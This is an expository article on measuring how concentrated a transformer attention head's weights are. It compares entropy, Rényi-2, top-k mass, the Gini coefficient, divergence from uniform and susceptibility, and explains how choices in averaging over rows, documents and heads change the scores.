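# Measuring how concentrated a transformer head's attention is, and comparing the result across datasets

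## Attention heads and what concentration means

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the type of neural network behind most large language models. It moves information between positions in a text. For every position, the head divides a fixed total weight among the positions it can draw on, and it takes more from those with more weight. Some heads put nearly all of the weight on one position, while others spread it almost evenly. Researchers call this difference concentration and usually measure it with entropy, a quantity from information theory that is low when the weight is on one position and high when it is spread out. They use the scores to compare heads and also to infer what a head does, which is riskier.

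### From tokens to an attention row

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If each word in "Birds eat small seeds" is one token, the model turns the sentence into four vectors (lists of numbers) and passes them through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a text-generating model from OpenAI, has 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. So does the base version of BERT, a Google model that learns by filling in hidden words. Each layer also contains a feedforward network, but it processes each position separately, so only the heads carry information between positions.

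*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running vector at each position the "residual stream". This vector is the token's original vector plus everything the earlier layers have added to it. A head reads from the stream and adds its output back in. The heads of one layer work in parallel and their outputs add up, so it makes sense to study one head at a time. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model's prediction comes from those scores.

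Inside a head, learned matrices turn the stream at each position into a query, a key and a value, all of them shorter vectors. The query belongs to the position that receives information. The key and the value belong to a position that may supply it: the key helps to settle how much weight that position gets, and the value carries the content. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out the calculation. To find the weight that position *i* gives to position *j*, the head takes the dot product of the query at *i* and the key at *j*, then divides by the square root of *d*, the number of entries in those vectors. The softmax function turns the resulting scores *s* into weights:

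$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{\sum_{l} \exp(s_{il})}$$

Exponentials are always positive, and the division makes the weights sum to one. Suppose the query comes from "seeds" and the scores for "Birds", "eat", "small" and "seeds" are 0, 1.79, 0.69 and 0. Their exponentials are about 1, 6, 2 and 1, which add up to 10, so the weights are 0.1, 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1. Those four weights are the attention row of "seeds".

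A head with a row like that is plausible. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) found a head in BERT's eighth layer that, when the query is the direct object of a verb, puts its largest weight on that verb 86.8% of the time.

GPT-2 and its successors predict each token without access to later ones, so a causal mask gives every later position a weight of zero. "Seeds" comes last, so all four positions are visible to it. Only "Birds" and "eat" are visible to "eat", and the row for "Birds" has a single weight, which must be 1. BERT has no causal mask, so every token in its input is visible to every other. The number of visible keys, *n*, is therefore the same for every token in a BERT input, but grows by one with each token in GPT-2.

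The head then multiplies each value vector by its weight in the row, sums the results, multiplies the sum by an output matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at "seeds".

### Attention entropy

The entropy of an attention row is

$$H_i = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij} \log \alpha_{ij}$$

where a weight of zero contributes nothing. With the natural logarithm the unit is the nat. For the row of "seeds" the four terms are 0.230, 0.306, 0.322 and 0.230, and they add up to 1.09 nats. A uniform row gives log *n*, the highest value possible, and a row with all its weight on one key gives zero.

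| Weights on "Birds", "eat", "small", "seeds" | Entropy (nats) | Effective number of keys |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 | 1.09 | 2.97 |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.39 | 4 |
| 0, 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the exponential of the entropy, which is the number of equally weighted keys that would give the same entropy. In the first row, one key holds 60% of the weight, but the row still counts as almost three keys because the three smaller weights contribute more than two thirds of the entropy. A measure based only on the largest weight would make this row seem much more concentrated.

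### What entropy leaves out

A description of a head usually needs to cover how concentrated its attention is, where the weight goes, how far away that is, and how much the head writes into the residual stream. These properties are easy to confuse, and entropy measures only the first.

Swapping the weights of "Birds" and "eat", so that the subject gets 0.6 and the verb 0.1, leaves the entropy at 1.09 nats, because the formula adds up the same four terms in a different order. But the head now attends mostly to the subject instead of the verb. To find out where attention goes, one has to label the tokens. Vig and Belinkov (2019), in *Analyzing the Structure of Attention in a Transformer Language Model*, did this for GPT-2 small by adding up the weight on each part of speech. One head in a late layer gave 43% of its attention to nouns, compared with an average of 21% across all heads.

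Attention distance is also distinct from entropy. In the original row, the mean distance from "seeds" to each key, weighted by attention, is 1.7 tokens. After the exchange it is 2.2, but the entropy is the same. In real models the two quantities are somewhat correlated, since a head that spreads its weight over a whole sentence has to include distant tokens. Vig and Belinkov found a correlation of 0.61 across GPT-2's heads. But the head with the longest mean distance, 14.2 tokens, had one of the lowest entropies, 0.41, because it attends to individual words in repeated phrases, and the repetitions are often far apart.

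How much a head writes depends on the lengths of the vectors it sums as well as their weights, but the attention row contains only the weights. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) point out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that a large weight on a very short vector adds almost nothing to the output. If the vector from "eat" has length 0.1 and the one from "small" has length 1, then "eat" contributes 0.06 and "small" contributes 0.2, although "eat" has three times the weight. They propose measuring weight times vector length.

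The correction matters for BERT, whose inputs contain a separator token, [SEP], that receives a lot of attention (researchers now call such a token an attention sink). On 992 Wikipedia sequences, Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between the weight on [SEP] and the length of its vector, so the two largely cancel. For ordinary tokens the correlation was −0.06. They also found that common words have shorter vectors than rare ones, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its vector length, while frequency had almost no relation to the attention weight (0.06). BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words through their shorter vectors, which measures of the weights alone can't detect.

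### How the measure entered the field

Attention entropy is older than the transformer. In *Agreement-based Joint Training for Bidirectional Attention-based Neural Machine Translation*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2015) defined it under that name for recurrent translation networks, which read a sentence one word at a time and have a single attention mechanism instead of many heads. They trained a Chinese-to-English and an English-to-Chinese model to agree on which words correspond, and wanted to show that this narrowed attention. For each English word, they averaged the entropy over its occurrences in a Chinese-English parallel corpus. Attention was broader for frequent words than for rare ones, with an average entropy of 2.21 for "to" and 0.19 for "noticing". Joint training lowered these to 1.80 and 0.01.

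Later work tends to credit this formula to Ghader and Monz (2017), whose paper *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* also applied it to recurrent networks, this time for German-to-English translation. Their analysis used 508 sentence pairs in which people had marked the corresponding words. Entropy was low when the model produced nouns and higher when it produced verbs. The model predicted verbs more accurately than nouns, and for verbs the entropy had little correlation with the prediction error, so the higher entropy does not seem to be a sign of trouble with verbs. Ghader and Monz concluded that translating a verb requires information from several parts of the source sentence: the auxiliary, the subject and the object. In both of these papers the score describes a kind of word, since the models had no heads to score.

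In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied the 48 heads in the encoder of a translation transformer (the half that reads the source sentence). They measured each head's "confidence" rather than its entropy. Confidence is the largest weight in each row, leaving out the end-of-sentence symbol, averaged over the tokens of a development set. The results they show come from an English-Russian model trained on six million pairs of film and television subtitles. Heads that attend most to the neighbouring word all scored above 0.8, as they did in the German and French models. Confidence also agreed reasonably well with an estimate of how much each head contributes to the output. The one clear exception was the most important head in the first layer, which had low confidence and tends to attend most to the rarest word in the sentence.

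The terminology was inconsistent from the start. *Adaptively Sparse Transformers* (2019) also measures the "confidence" of heads, but defines it as the average weight on the previous token. This measures where attention goes, not how concentrated it is, so a head that put all its weight on the next token would score zero.

Clark and colleagues computed the average attention entropy of each of BERT's 144 heads over 1,000 random Wikipedia segments, each made up of two consecutive paragraphs and at most 128 tokens long. Some heads, mostly in the lower layers, had very broad attention and typically gave no single word more than 10% of it. They also computed the entropy from [CLS] alone, the token at the start of every BERT input. In the last layer it was 3.89 nats, equivalent to attention spread evenly over about 49 keys. They attribute this breadth to BERT's training, which uses [CLS] to judge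 whether two passages belong together, so the token has to gather information from the whole input.

Vig and Belinkov also measured attention entropy, using GPT-2 small on 10,000 single sentences from Wikipedia, averaging 27.7 tokens. They removed the weight on each sentence's first token, which received 57% of all attention on average, and rescaled the remaining weights to sum to one. They also dropped rows in which the first token received more than 90% of the attention. Clark and colleagues mention no such step for BERT's separators. So although both papers report entropy on Wikipedia text, two heads with an entropy of 0.41, one from each paper, are not necessarily equally concentrated.

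### A score belongs to a head and a set of inputs

All of these numbers are averages over some body of text. In its simplest form, the entropy of head *h* on a dataset *D* is

$$\bar{H}(h, D) = \text{the mean of } H_i \text{ over all attention rows that } h \text{ produces on } D$$

People often drop the *D* and shorten "this head had low entropy on these sentences" to "this is a low-entropy head". That is harmless if the score barely changes from one text to another, which may be true of some heads. Vig and Belinkov measured how much each head's weights vary between sentences on a scale from 0 to 1, and a head that attends to the previous token scored 0.004. A head whose rows hardly depend on the words will have much the same entropy on any text of the same length.

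Other heads do depend on the words. The BERT head that links objects to their verbs gives most of its attention to [SEP] when the query is not a noun. Its average score therefore mixes two patterns in proportions that depend on the text, so the score will shift with the text unless both patterns are equally concentrated. Text length also affects the score, even when the pattern stays the same. The entropy of a row with 28 visible keys cannot exceed 3.33 nats, so BERT's 3.89 could not have come from sentences as short as Vig and Belinkov's average.

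The early papers offer little direct evidence on how large such shifts are. Voita and colleagues compared two domains and found that the best head for finding a verb's subject was right 77% of the time in a model trained on subtitles, but 45% of the time in a model trained on data from the WMT translation competition. They suspect that the subtitle model has to attend more to this relation because subtitles contain many more first- and second-person verbs. But the two models were trained separately, so the comparison doesn't show how a single fixed head would behave on both kinds of text.

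Later work still omits the dataset when describing what a head does. In *Opening the Black Box*, Ballout, Krumnack and colleagues (2023) trained BERT further on nested arithmetic such as "the maximum of 2, 3 and the minimum of 1 and 5". They take low entropy as a possible sign that a head is specialised, and high entropy as a sign that the model is uncertain about which tokens matter. That reading doesn't fit well with the rare-word head in the translation models, which has a definite function but a low confidence score, or with Ghader and Monz's verbs. Ballout and colleagues plot the entropies for two short sequences and one longer one, find some of the lowest values in layers 6 and 10, and conclude that these layers have specialised tasks. They may well be right about nested arithmetic, since training layer 10 alone on an easier version of the task gave 86.1% accuracy, against 80.8% for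 layer 12. But three sequences of brackets and digits are weak evidence of how the same heads would behave on a newspaper article.

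## Choosing a concentration measure

Entropy reduces an attention row to one number, so two very different rows can have the same value. Suppose a query can see 100 keys. In row A, one key has a weight of 0.5 and the other 99 share the remaining half equally (about 0.005 each). In row B, 20 keys have a weight of 0.05 each and the other 80 have none. The entropies are almost equal, at 2.99 nats for row A and 3.00 for row B, even though a head with row A takes half of its input from one token and a head with row B averages 20 tokens.

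Other measures give the two rows different values, but which row is more concentrated depends on the measure. The table gives the values for both rows and for the two extremes, again with 100 keys.

| Measure | Uniform attention | All weight on one key | Row A | Row B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy (nats) | 4.61 | 0 | 2.99 | 3.00 |
| Effective number of keys | 100 | 1 | 19.9 | 20 |
| Rényi-2 entropy (nats) | 4.61 | 0 | 1.38 | 3.00 |
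| Rényi-2 effective number | 100 | 1 | 4.0 | 20 |
| Largest weight | 0.01 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| Mass on the top 5 keys | 0.05 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.25 |
| Mass on the top 20 keys | 0.20 | 1 | 0.60 | 1 |
| Keys needed for 90% of the mass | 90 | 1 | 81 | 18 |
| Gini coefficient | 0 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.80 |
| Divergence from uniform (nats) | 0 | 4.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 |

Row A is far more concentrated according to the largest weight and the Rényi-2 measures, but Row B is more concentrated according to the Gini coefficient and the number of keys needed for 90% of the mass.

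### Effective numbers and the largest weight

The effective number of keys, exp(*H*), ranges from 1 to *n*. It is sensitive to the many keys with little weight, which contribute 2.64 of row A's 2.99 nats of entropy.

Squaring the weights makes the tail matter much less. The Rényi-2 entropy and its effective number are

$$H_2 = -\log \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j^2, \qquad N_2 = \frac{1}{\sum_{j} \alpha_j^2}$$

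They have the same ranges as entropy and exp(*H*). In row A, the large weight adds 0.25 to the sum of squares and the other 99 together add only 0.0025, so *N*₂ is close to 4, the value the large weight would give by itself. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) makes the same comparison when measuring how widely a set of text embeddings (vectors that represent texts) is spread. It notes that the entropy-based count is more sensitive to a heavy tail than the one based on squares, so the two can differ in size even when they agree in direction.

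"Effective number of keys" can mean either *N*₂ or exp(*H*). *Query-Oblivious Coresets for Softmax Attention* (2026), which approximates attention using a subset of the keys, uses the phrase for *N*₂, also known as the participation ratio, while other researchers use it for exp(*H*). The paper classes a head on a given prompt as close to selecting a single key if the head's average participation ratio is at most 16. Row A is well below that threshold and row B is above it. If someone applied the same threshold to exp(*H*), both rows would exceed it.

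Both entropies belong to a family with an adjustable order *a*:

$$H_a = \frac{1}{1-a} \log \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j^{\,a}$$

Rényi entropy of order *a* becomes Shannon entropy as *a* approaches 1, and approaches minus the logarithm of the largest weight as *a* grows without limit. Higher orders emphasize peaks more, which is why *Rényi Attention Entropy for Patch Pruning* (2026) uses this family to score image patches. For row A, the effective number falls from 100 at order 0, which counts every key with nonzero weight, to 19.9 at order 1, 4.0 at order 2 and 2 in the limit. For row B, it is 20 at every order because the nonzero weights are all equal.

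The largest weight ranges from 1/*n* to 1. Voita and colleagues' "confidence" is an average of this quantity. The largest weight does not reflect how the head divides the remaining weight, so a row with two keys at 0.5 gets the same score as row A.

### Counting keys

Let α₍₁₎ be the largest weight in the row, α₍₂₎ the second largest, and so on. The mass on the top *k* keys, and the number of keys needed to reach 90% of the mass, are

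$$M_k = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_{(i)}, \qquad K_{90} = \text{the smallest } k \text{ with } M_k \geq 0.9$$

*M*ₖ ranges from *k*/*n* to 1, and *K*₉₀ from 1 to 0.9*n*, rounded up. Comparisons using *M*ₖ can depend heavily on *k*. Row A has more mass on its top *k* keys for every *k* up to 11, and row B has more for every *k* from 12 to 99. A researcher who chooses *k* after seeing the data could therefore make either row look more concentrated.

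*Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026), a study of attention in models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning, uses a hybrid measure as one of its robustness checks. The measure keeps the *k* largest weights, rescales them to sum to one and takes the entropy of the result. With *k* = 20, this gives 0.92 nats for row A and 3.00 for row B. That separates the two rows clearly, but the measure discards 40% of row A's weight before taking the entropy.

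*K*₉₀ depends on the tail more than any of the measures so far. Row A needs 81 keys because its one large weight covers only half the mass, and the small weights have to supply the rest. Entropy gives an upper bound on *K*₉₀, but the bound can be very loose. *Differentiable Entropy Regularization* (2025) cites a standard result that most of the mass fits into a set whose size is at most exponential in the entropy. A simple version of the argument, based on Markov's inequality, shows that 90% of the mass fits into at most exp(10*H*) keys. For row A, this is vastly more than the 100 keys available. For a row with an entropy of 0.1 nats, it guarantees that two keys are enough.

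In practice the relationship can be closer. *Exploiting Sparsity for Long Context Inference* (2025) measured the percentage of attention scores a model must keep to reach 95% of its normal performance on several task categories. Across categories, this percentage correlated at 0.85 with attention entropy, which was averaged over the first ten generated tokens of fifty samples per category. That supports using entropy as a rough guide to how many keys one could drop. But the 95% threshold is for performance, not attention mass, and a correlation across task categories doesn't show that entropy would identify the right heads.

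### The Gini coefficient

Economists use the Gini coefficient to measure inequality of income, and it works the same way for attention. With the weights sorted from smallest to largest, so that α₁ is now the smallest,

$$G = \frac{2 \sum_{u=1}^{n} u\, \alpha_u}{n \sum_{u} \alpha_u} - \frac{n+1}{n}$$

The Gini coefficient is 0 for uniform attention and reaches its maximum of 1 − 1/*n* when all the weight is on one of *n* keys, though sources often give the maximum as 1.

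If a head divides its weight equally among *m* of the *n* keys, the Gini coefficient is 1 − *m*/*n*. Row B therefore scores 0.80, mostly because 80 keys get no weight. Adding another 900 keys with no weight would raise the coefficient to 0.98, but entropy, both effective numbers, the largest weight and the key counts would stay the same. The Gini coefficient is therefore a poor choice for comparing texts of different lengths, unless the aim is to measure how much of the available text the head leaves out.

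*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), which studies individual features extracted from a model's internal state, computes the coefficient over only the *k* highest scores. On the top 20 keys, row A would score 0.79 and row B would score 0, which reverses their order over all 100 keys.

The reason for choosing this measure is sometimes only practical. *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers* (2026) prefers it to Shannon entropy because its values already lie between 0 and 1, so they are easy to combine with other weights. Entropy divided by log *n* also lies between 0 and 1, so it has the same advantage.

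Some papers report both the Gini coefficient and entropy. *Can an Easy-to-Hard Curriculum Make Reasoning Emerge in Small Language Models?* (2025) compares a GPT-2-type model trained on progressively harder material with a baseline, averaging over 288 heads and 1,000 prompts. The Gini coefficient fell from 0.863 to 0.860 and entropy rose from 1.054 to 1.076. Both changes point to slightly broader attention, but they are so small that the agreement means little. For a model that processes images, *LoopVL* (2026) computes entropy separately for each query but averages the attention over queries before computing the Gini coefficient, so any disagreement between the two measures could come from the averaging.

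### Divergence from uniform

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how distinguishable one distribution is from another. When the second distribution is uniform, it reduces to

$$D = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j \log \frac{\alpha_j}{1/n} = \log n - H$$

which ranges from 0 to log *n*. For rows with the same number of visible keys it contains exactly the same information as entropy, so it can't separate row A from row B either. What it adds is a baseline. Twenty equally weighted keys have a divergence of 1.61 nats if the query can see 100 keys, and 3.91 if it can see 1,000.

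*Attention Diagnostics* (Fields, 2026) uses this divergence to measure how selective a head is. An earlier post by Fields gives a reason for pairing it with attention. Among all rows with a given divergence from uniform, the one with the highest average score is a softmax of the scores. On this view, the divergence is a limit on how far a head departs from treating all tokens alike, and softmax achieves the highest average score within that limit. Fields stresses that this is an interpretation, since nothing in a model's training sets such a limit explicitly.

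### Matching the measure to the question

The effective number of keys suits the question of how many tokens a head draws on, including those that each contribute a little. The Rényi-2 effective number is better for finding out whether a few tokens dominate. It's also more informative than the largest weight because it can distinguish rows whose largest weights are equal. For example, it gives 2 for a row with two keys at 0.5 and 4 for row A, though the largest weight in both is 0.5.

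*K*₉₀ suits practical questions about which keys a model could skip. The mass on the top *k* keys suits cases with a reason to expect a particular *k*, such as a task with two relevant names. Divergence from uniform is useful for measuring how far the head is from weighting all keys equally.

Reporting exp(*H*) and *N*₂ together makes sense for a general description of a head. Their ratio is about 5 for row A and exactly 1 for row B, and a high ratio suggests a peak above a long tail. Computing both takes almost no extra computation because they use the same weights.

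### What drives entropy inside the softmax

Softmax depends only on the differences between scores: adding 3 to every score in a row changes nothing. So entropy has to depend on how much the scores vary, and for nearly uniform attention there is a simple formula for this. Kim, Kawano and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Dimensional Analysis*, derive it by writing each score as the row's mean plus a deviation δ, with *v* for the variance, the average of δ² over the keys. If the deviations are small, the exponentials add up to about *n*(1 + *v*/2), so the logarithm of each weight is roughly

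$$\log \alpha_j \approx \delta_j - \log n - \frac{v}{2}$$

Entropy is minus the weighted average of these logarithms. The weighted average of the deviations is about *v*, since keys with higher scores get more weight. Putting this together gives

$$H \approx \log n + \frac{v}{2} - v = \log n - \frac{v}{2}$$

with an error on the order of the largest deviation cubed. In the four-word example from the previous section, the scores 0, 1.79, 0.69 and 0 have a variance of 0.54. The formula gives 1.12 nats and the true entropy is 1.09, which is close even though the row isn't especially uniform.

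Score variance can't replace entropy for concentrated heads. The formula badly overestimates entropy when a row has a sharp peak. In row A, the top score is 4.6 above all the others, but the variance is just 0.21 because only one score in a hundred is high. The formula gives 4.50 nats, or about 90 effective keys, when the true number is 19.9. It can also underestimate entropy. If the 80 ignored keys in row B have scores 10 below the rest, the variance is 16 and the formula gives a negative entropy, which is impossible.

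The formula explains why heads with larger queries and keys tend to be more concentrated. Kim and colleagues show that if the entries of the queries and keys are independent, average zero, and have standard deviations *s*_Q and *s*_K, then the dot product has variance *d* *s*_Q² *s*_K². Dividing the scores by √*d* reduces this to *s*_Q² *s*_K², so doubling every entry of the queries quadruples the variance. If both standard deviations are 1, the entropy is about half a nat below log *n*, the same as if attention were spread evenly over about 61% of the visible keys. Training makes particular queries match particular keys, which violates the independence assumption, so the result describes an untrained model better than a trained one.

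Measurements from early in training fit this account. *Learning Less Is More* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared six variants of a language model with about 270 million parameters after 3% of training. The average size of the scores in the upper layers ranged from 0.97 to 1.31 across the variants, and entropy ranged from 0.725 down to 0.621, with larger scores accompanying lower entropy. The variants differ in architecture, so this is only a correlation. In a separate experiment, Zhu and colleagues temporarily cut the learning rate of the upper layers' query and key matrices to a quarter, changing nothing else. The scores grew more slowly and entropy stayed higher for longer, which is better evidence that score size drives concentration.

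### Susceptibility as a second number

Entropy describes how concentrated a row is now, but not how easily that would change. Suppose we multiply every score in a row by a factor β, which is 1 in the actual model. Increasing β usually sharpens attention, and Fields shows that the rate at which the divergence from uniform grows, at β = 1, equals the variance of the scores, with each key counted in proportion to its attention weight. Since the logarithm of a weight differs from its score only by a constant that is the same across the row, the attention weights are enough to compute it:

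$$\frac{dD}{d\beta}\bigg|_{\beta=1} = \mathrm{Var}_{\alpha}(\log \alpha) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j \left(\log \alpha_j + H\right)^2$$

Fields calls this quantity susceptibility. It is not the *v* of the previous formula, which counts all keys equally.

Susceptibility distinguishes row A, where it is 5.28, from row B, where it is 0 because all the keys with any weight have the same weight. Multiplying all the scores by 1.1 raises the top weight in row A from 0.50 to 0.61 and lowers the effective number of keys from 19.9 to about 11.5. Row B doesn't change, because its equal scores stay equal. To make rows of different lengths more comparable, Fields divides susceptibility by (log *n*)², which gives 0.25 for row A.

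Susceptibility is harder to interpret than entropy because it is low at both extremes. With 100 keys, it is 0 for uniform attention, 5.28 when one key has half the weight and the rest share the remainder equally, and only 0.84 when that key has 0.99. A low value could therefore mean that attention is uniform or that nearly all of it is on one token, and only a concentration measure can distinguish the two. Fields expected susceptibility to stay low in certain GPT-2 heads whether or not a prompt involved their task, but it changed between the two kinds of prompt, and Fields leaves open what it captures. One possible reason for the change is that susceptibility is high when a head's attention moves only part of the way towards a single token.

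It also measures only one kind of sensitivity. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, consider how fast each weight changes when its own score changes, which is α(1 − α), and add this up over the keys. Since the weights sum to one, the total is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j (1 - \alpha_j) = 1 - \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j^2 = 1 - \exp(-H_2)$$

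This quantity is the Rényi-2 entropy on another scale. Ostmeier and colleagues use Rényi-2 entropy to predict whether a model's answer is correct. The quantity is 0.75 for row A and 0.95 for row B, so row B is more sensitive to changes in individual scores, although scaling all the scores together does not affect row B. A claim that a head's attention is "stable" needs to specify which kind of change is meant.

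### Why distance needs its own number

None of these measures uses the positions of the keys, so they don't measure how far a head attends. The GPT-2 head discussed earlier, which links distant repetitions, is both concentrated and far-reaching. Work on image models shows that a change in training can also move attention distance and entropy in opposite directions.

Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, trained small vision transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens. The models have eight layers of eight heads and divide each image into an 8 × 8 grid of patches. For every head, Santiago Toledo and Martínez computed normalised entropy and the mean attention distance:

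$$\mathrm{MAD} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{ij}\, \delta(i,j)$$

Here δ(*i*, *j*) is the distance between patches *i* and *j* as a fraction of the grid's diagonal. A head that attends only to the query's own patch has a distance of 0. A low distance doesn't show whether the head attends to one neighbour or many.

The experiments used CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, and varied how the training images were altered. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another, and AutoAugment applies varied geometric and colour changes. Each head's value is averaged over 5,000 test images, and the ranges below run from the lowest head to the highest.

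| Training | Mean attention distance | Normalised entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.316–0.588 | 0.551–0.958 |
| CutMix added | 0.021–0.427 | 0.096–0.941 |
| AutoAugment added | 0.254–0.436 | 0.763–0.986 |

With CutMix, the ranges of distance and entropy both shift down, and someone using either measure alone would reach much the same conclusion, that some heads now concentrate on nearby patches. With AutoAugment, distances get shorter but entropy goes up. The most concentrated head has an entropy equivalent to about 10 equally weighted patches out of 64 in the baseline and about 24 with AutoAugment. Someone who measured only distance would conclude that attention had become more local, and might wrongly assume that it had also narrowed.

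Part of the drop in distance may result from the broader attention. Uniform attention on this grid has a mean distance of 0.42, so the baseline head at 0.588 must put extra weight on distant patches. As such a head spreads its weight more evenly, its distance falls towards 0.42, and the highest value with AutoAugment is 0.436. Broader attention can't explain why the lowest distance also fell, from 0.316 to 0.254.

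Santiago Toledo and Martínez focus on the lowest distance in each model. They find that AutoAugment has a negligible effect on it compared with CutMix, and suggest that AutoAugment doesn't change the geometry of attention. But the lowest entropy rises from 0.551 to 0.763, which is hard to reconcile with that. However, they trained each model only once, and the ranges don't show whether the same head is at the extreme in both columns. A scatter plot with one point per head would show this, and they provide one for some of the models, though not for AutoAugment alone. HeadVis, a tool described on the Transformer Circuits Thread, draws such plots for language models with any two metrics as the axes.

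## Turning attention rows into one score per head

A 2,000-token document produces 2,000 attention rows in every head, and a dataset may contain thousands of documents. To give a head a single score, such as an entropy of 1.5 nats, researchers must choose which rows to include and how to combine them. These choices vary between papers and sometimes go unexplained, and they can change the score by more than a nat for the same head on the same text.

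### Which rows to count

The simplest approach is to average over every query position. In a model with a causal mask this includes many rows that can't have a high entropy. The first row always scores 0, and the second can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats. Take a head that always spreads its attention evenly over the visible keys. Its row at position *i* has an entropy of log *i*, so over a text of *T* tokens the mean is

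$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T} \log i = \frac{\log T!}{T} \approx \log T - 1$$

With 100 tokens, the mean is 3.64 nats and the last row scores 4.61. Counting only positions 51 to 100 gives 4.31.

*Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (2024) averages over all positions and all heads in a layer, so early rows count as much as late ones. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) divides by *T* − 1 instead of *T*, which in effect leaves out the first row but makes little difference in a long text. A researcher can instead set a minimum number of visible keys, or divide each row's entropy by the logarithm of its number of visible keys before averaging, as *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* does. The problem does not arise for BERT or the image models of Santiago Toledo and Martínez, because all queries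 in an input see the same number of keys.

Another option is to use a single row per input. Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues (2025), in *Integral Transformer*, measured entropy only at the last token of each sample, because they considered it the most meaningful token and the one that attends to the most tokens. They used 1,600 samples, 200 from each of eight question-answering and reasoning tasks, to compare a standard transformer with their own design and two earlier designs that allow negative attention weights. The standard model had the lowest entropy and the two earlier designs had the highest.

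Part of that difference may come from how they handled negative weights, for which entropy is undefined. They subtracted the smallest weight in the row from every weight, then divided by the new total. Suppose a head gives one key out of 100 a weight of 1.2, another −0.2 and the rest 0. After this adjustment, the 98 keys that had zero weight hold 93% of the total, and the entropy is 4.52 nats, close to the maximum of 4.61.

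Using the last token also limits what the result describes. Each of these samples ends with a candidate answer, so the last token is the end of the answer. But the model predicts the start of the answer from the token just before it, and a head that retrieves the answer from the context would have to do so there or earlier. To study how a model arrives at an answer, it's better to use the last token before the answer. For a general description of a head, it's better to use all rows beyond some minimum position, because a single position per document may be unusual (it could always be a colon, for instance).

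### Averaging over tokens or documents

Suppose a dataset contains 99 messages of 10 tokens each, on which a head has a mean entropy of 1 nat, and one article of 990 tokens, on which it has a mean of 4. Averaging over all tokens gives 2.5 nats, because half of the tokens are in the article. Averaging within each document first, and then over documents, gives 1.03:

$$\bar{H}(h, D) = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{d \in D} \frac{1}{|Q_d|} \sum_{i \in Q_d} H_i^{(h,d)}$$

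Here |*D*| is the number of documents and *Q*_d is the set of query positions included from document *d*. *Should We Attend More or Less?* (2023), a study of bias in language models, likewise averages within each sentence first.

The token average describes the head on a typical token, and the document average describes it on a typical document. The document average is usually safer for comparing datasets because a few very long texts can't dominate it. Cutting the text into windows of equal length removes the difference between the two averages if every window supplies the same number of queries. For example, *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) takes 102,400 queries from 100 windows of 2,048 tokens. However, a window may begin in the middle of a document, and the head then can't attend to the earlier text.

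### Why entropy comes before averaging

Suppose a head reads two inputs with two keys each. It puts all its weight on the first key in one input and on the second key in the other.

| | Key 1 | Key 2 | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Input B | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mean row | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.69 |

Suppose a head puts all its attention on one key for one input and on a different key for another. The mean of the two rows' entropies is 0, which is right because the head never divides its attention. The entropy of the mean row is log 2, the highest value possible with two keys. With 100 inputs and a different key each time, the mean row would be uniform over 100 keys, and the head would appear not to select anything.

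The error always goes in the same direction. Entropy is a concave function, so by Jensen's inequality the entropy of an average is at least as large as the average of the entropies. For *m* rows α⁽¹⁾ to α⁽ᵐ⁾ with mean ᾱ, the difference is

$$H(\bar{\alpha}) - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m} H(\alpha^{(r)}) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m} \sum_{j} \alpha^{(r)}_j \log \frac{\alpha^{(r)}_j}{\bar{\alpha}_j}$$

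The right-hand side is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence of the rows from their mean. It is zero only if all the rows are identical, and it can't exceed log *m*.

Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026) warn about this error in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*. They studied the heads that move information between groups of columns in TabPFN-2.5, a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. They point out that averaging the attention matrices over a batch of samples before taking the entropy, as a naive program would, systematically overestimates the entropy. They instead compute the entropy for each query in each sample and average the results.

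The paper adds that this average equals the conditional entropy of the key given the query. That is true if "query" means a particular position in a particular sample. If it means only the position, the conditional entropy is what the naive program computes, so the definition alone doesn't rule out the mistake.

### Averaging over heads

The same inequality applies to the heads of a layer. *Accelerating Benchmarking of Functional Connectivity Modeling via Structure-aware Core-set Selection* (2026) proves that averaging attention over heads raises the entropy above the heads' mean entropy unless all the heads have identical rows. Sixteen heads that each put all their weight on a different key have a mean entropy of 0, but their averaged row has an entropy of log 16, or 2.77 nats.

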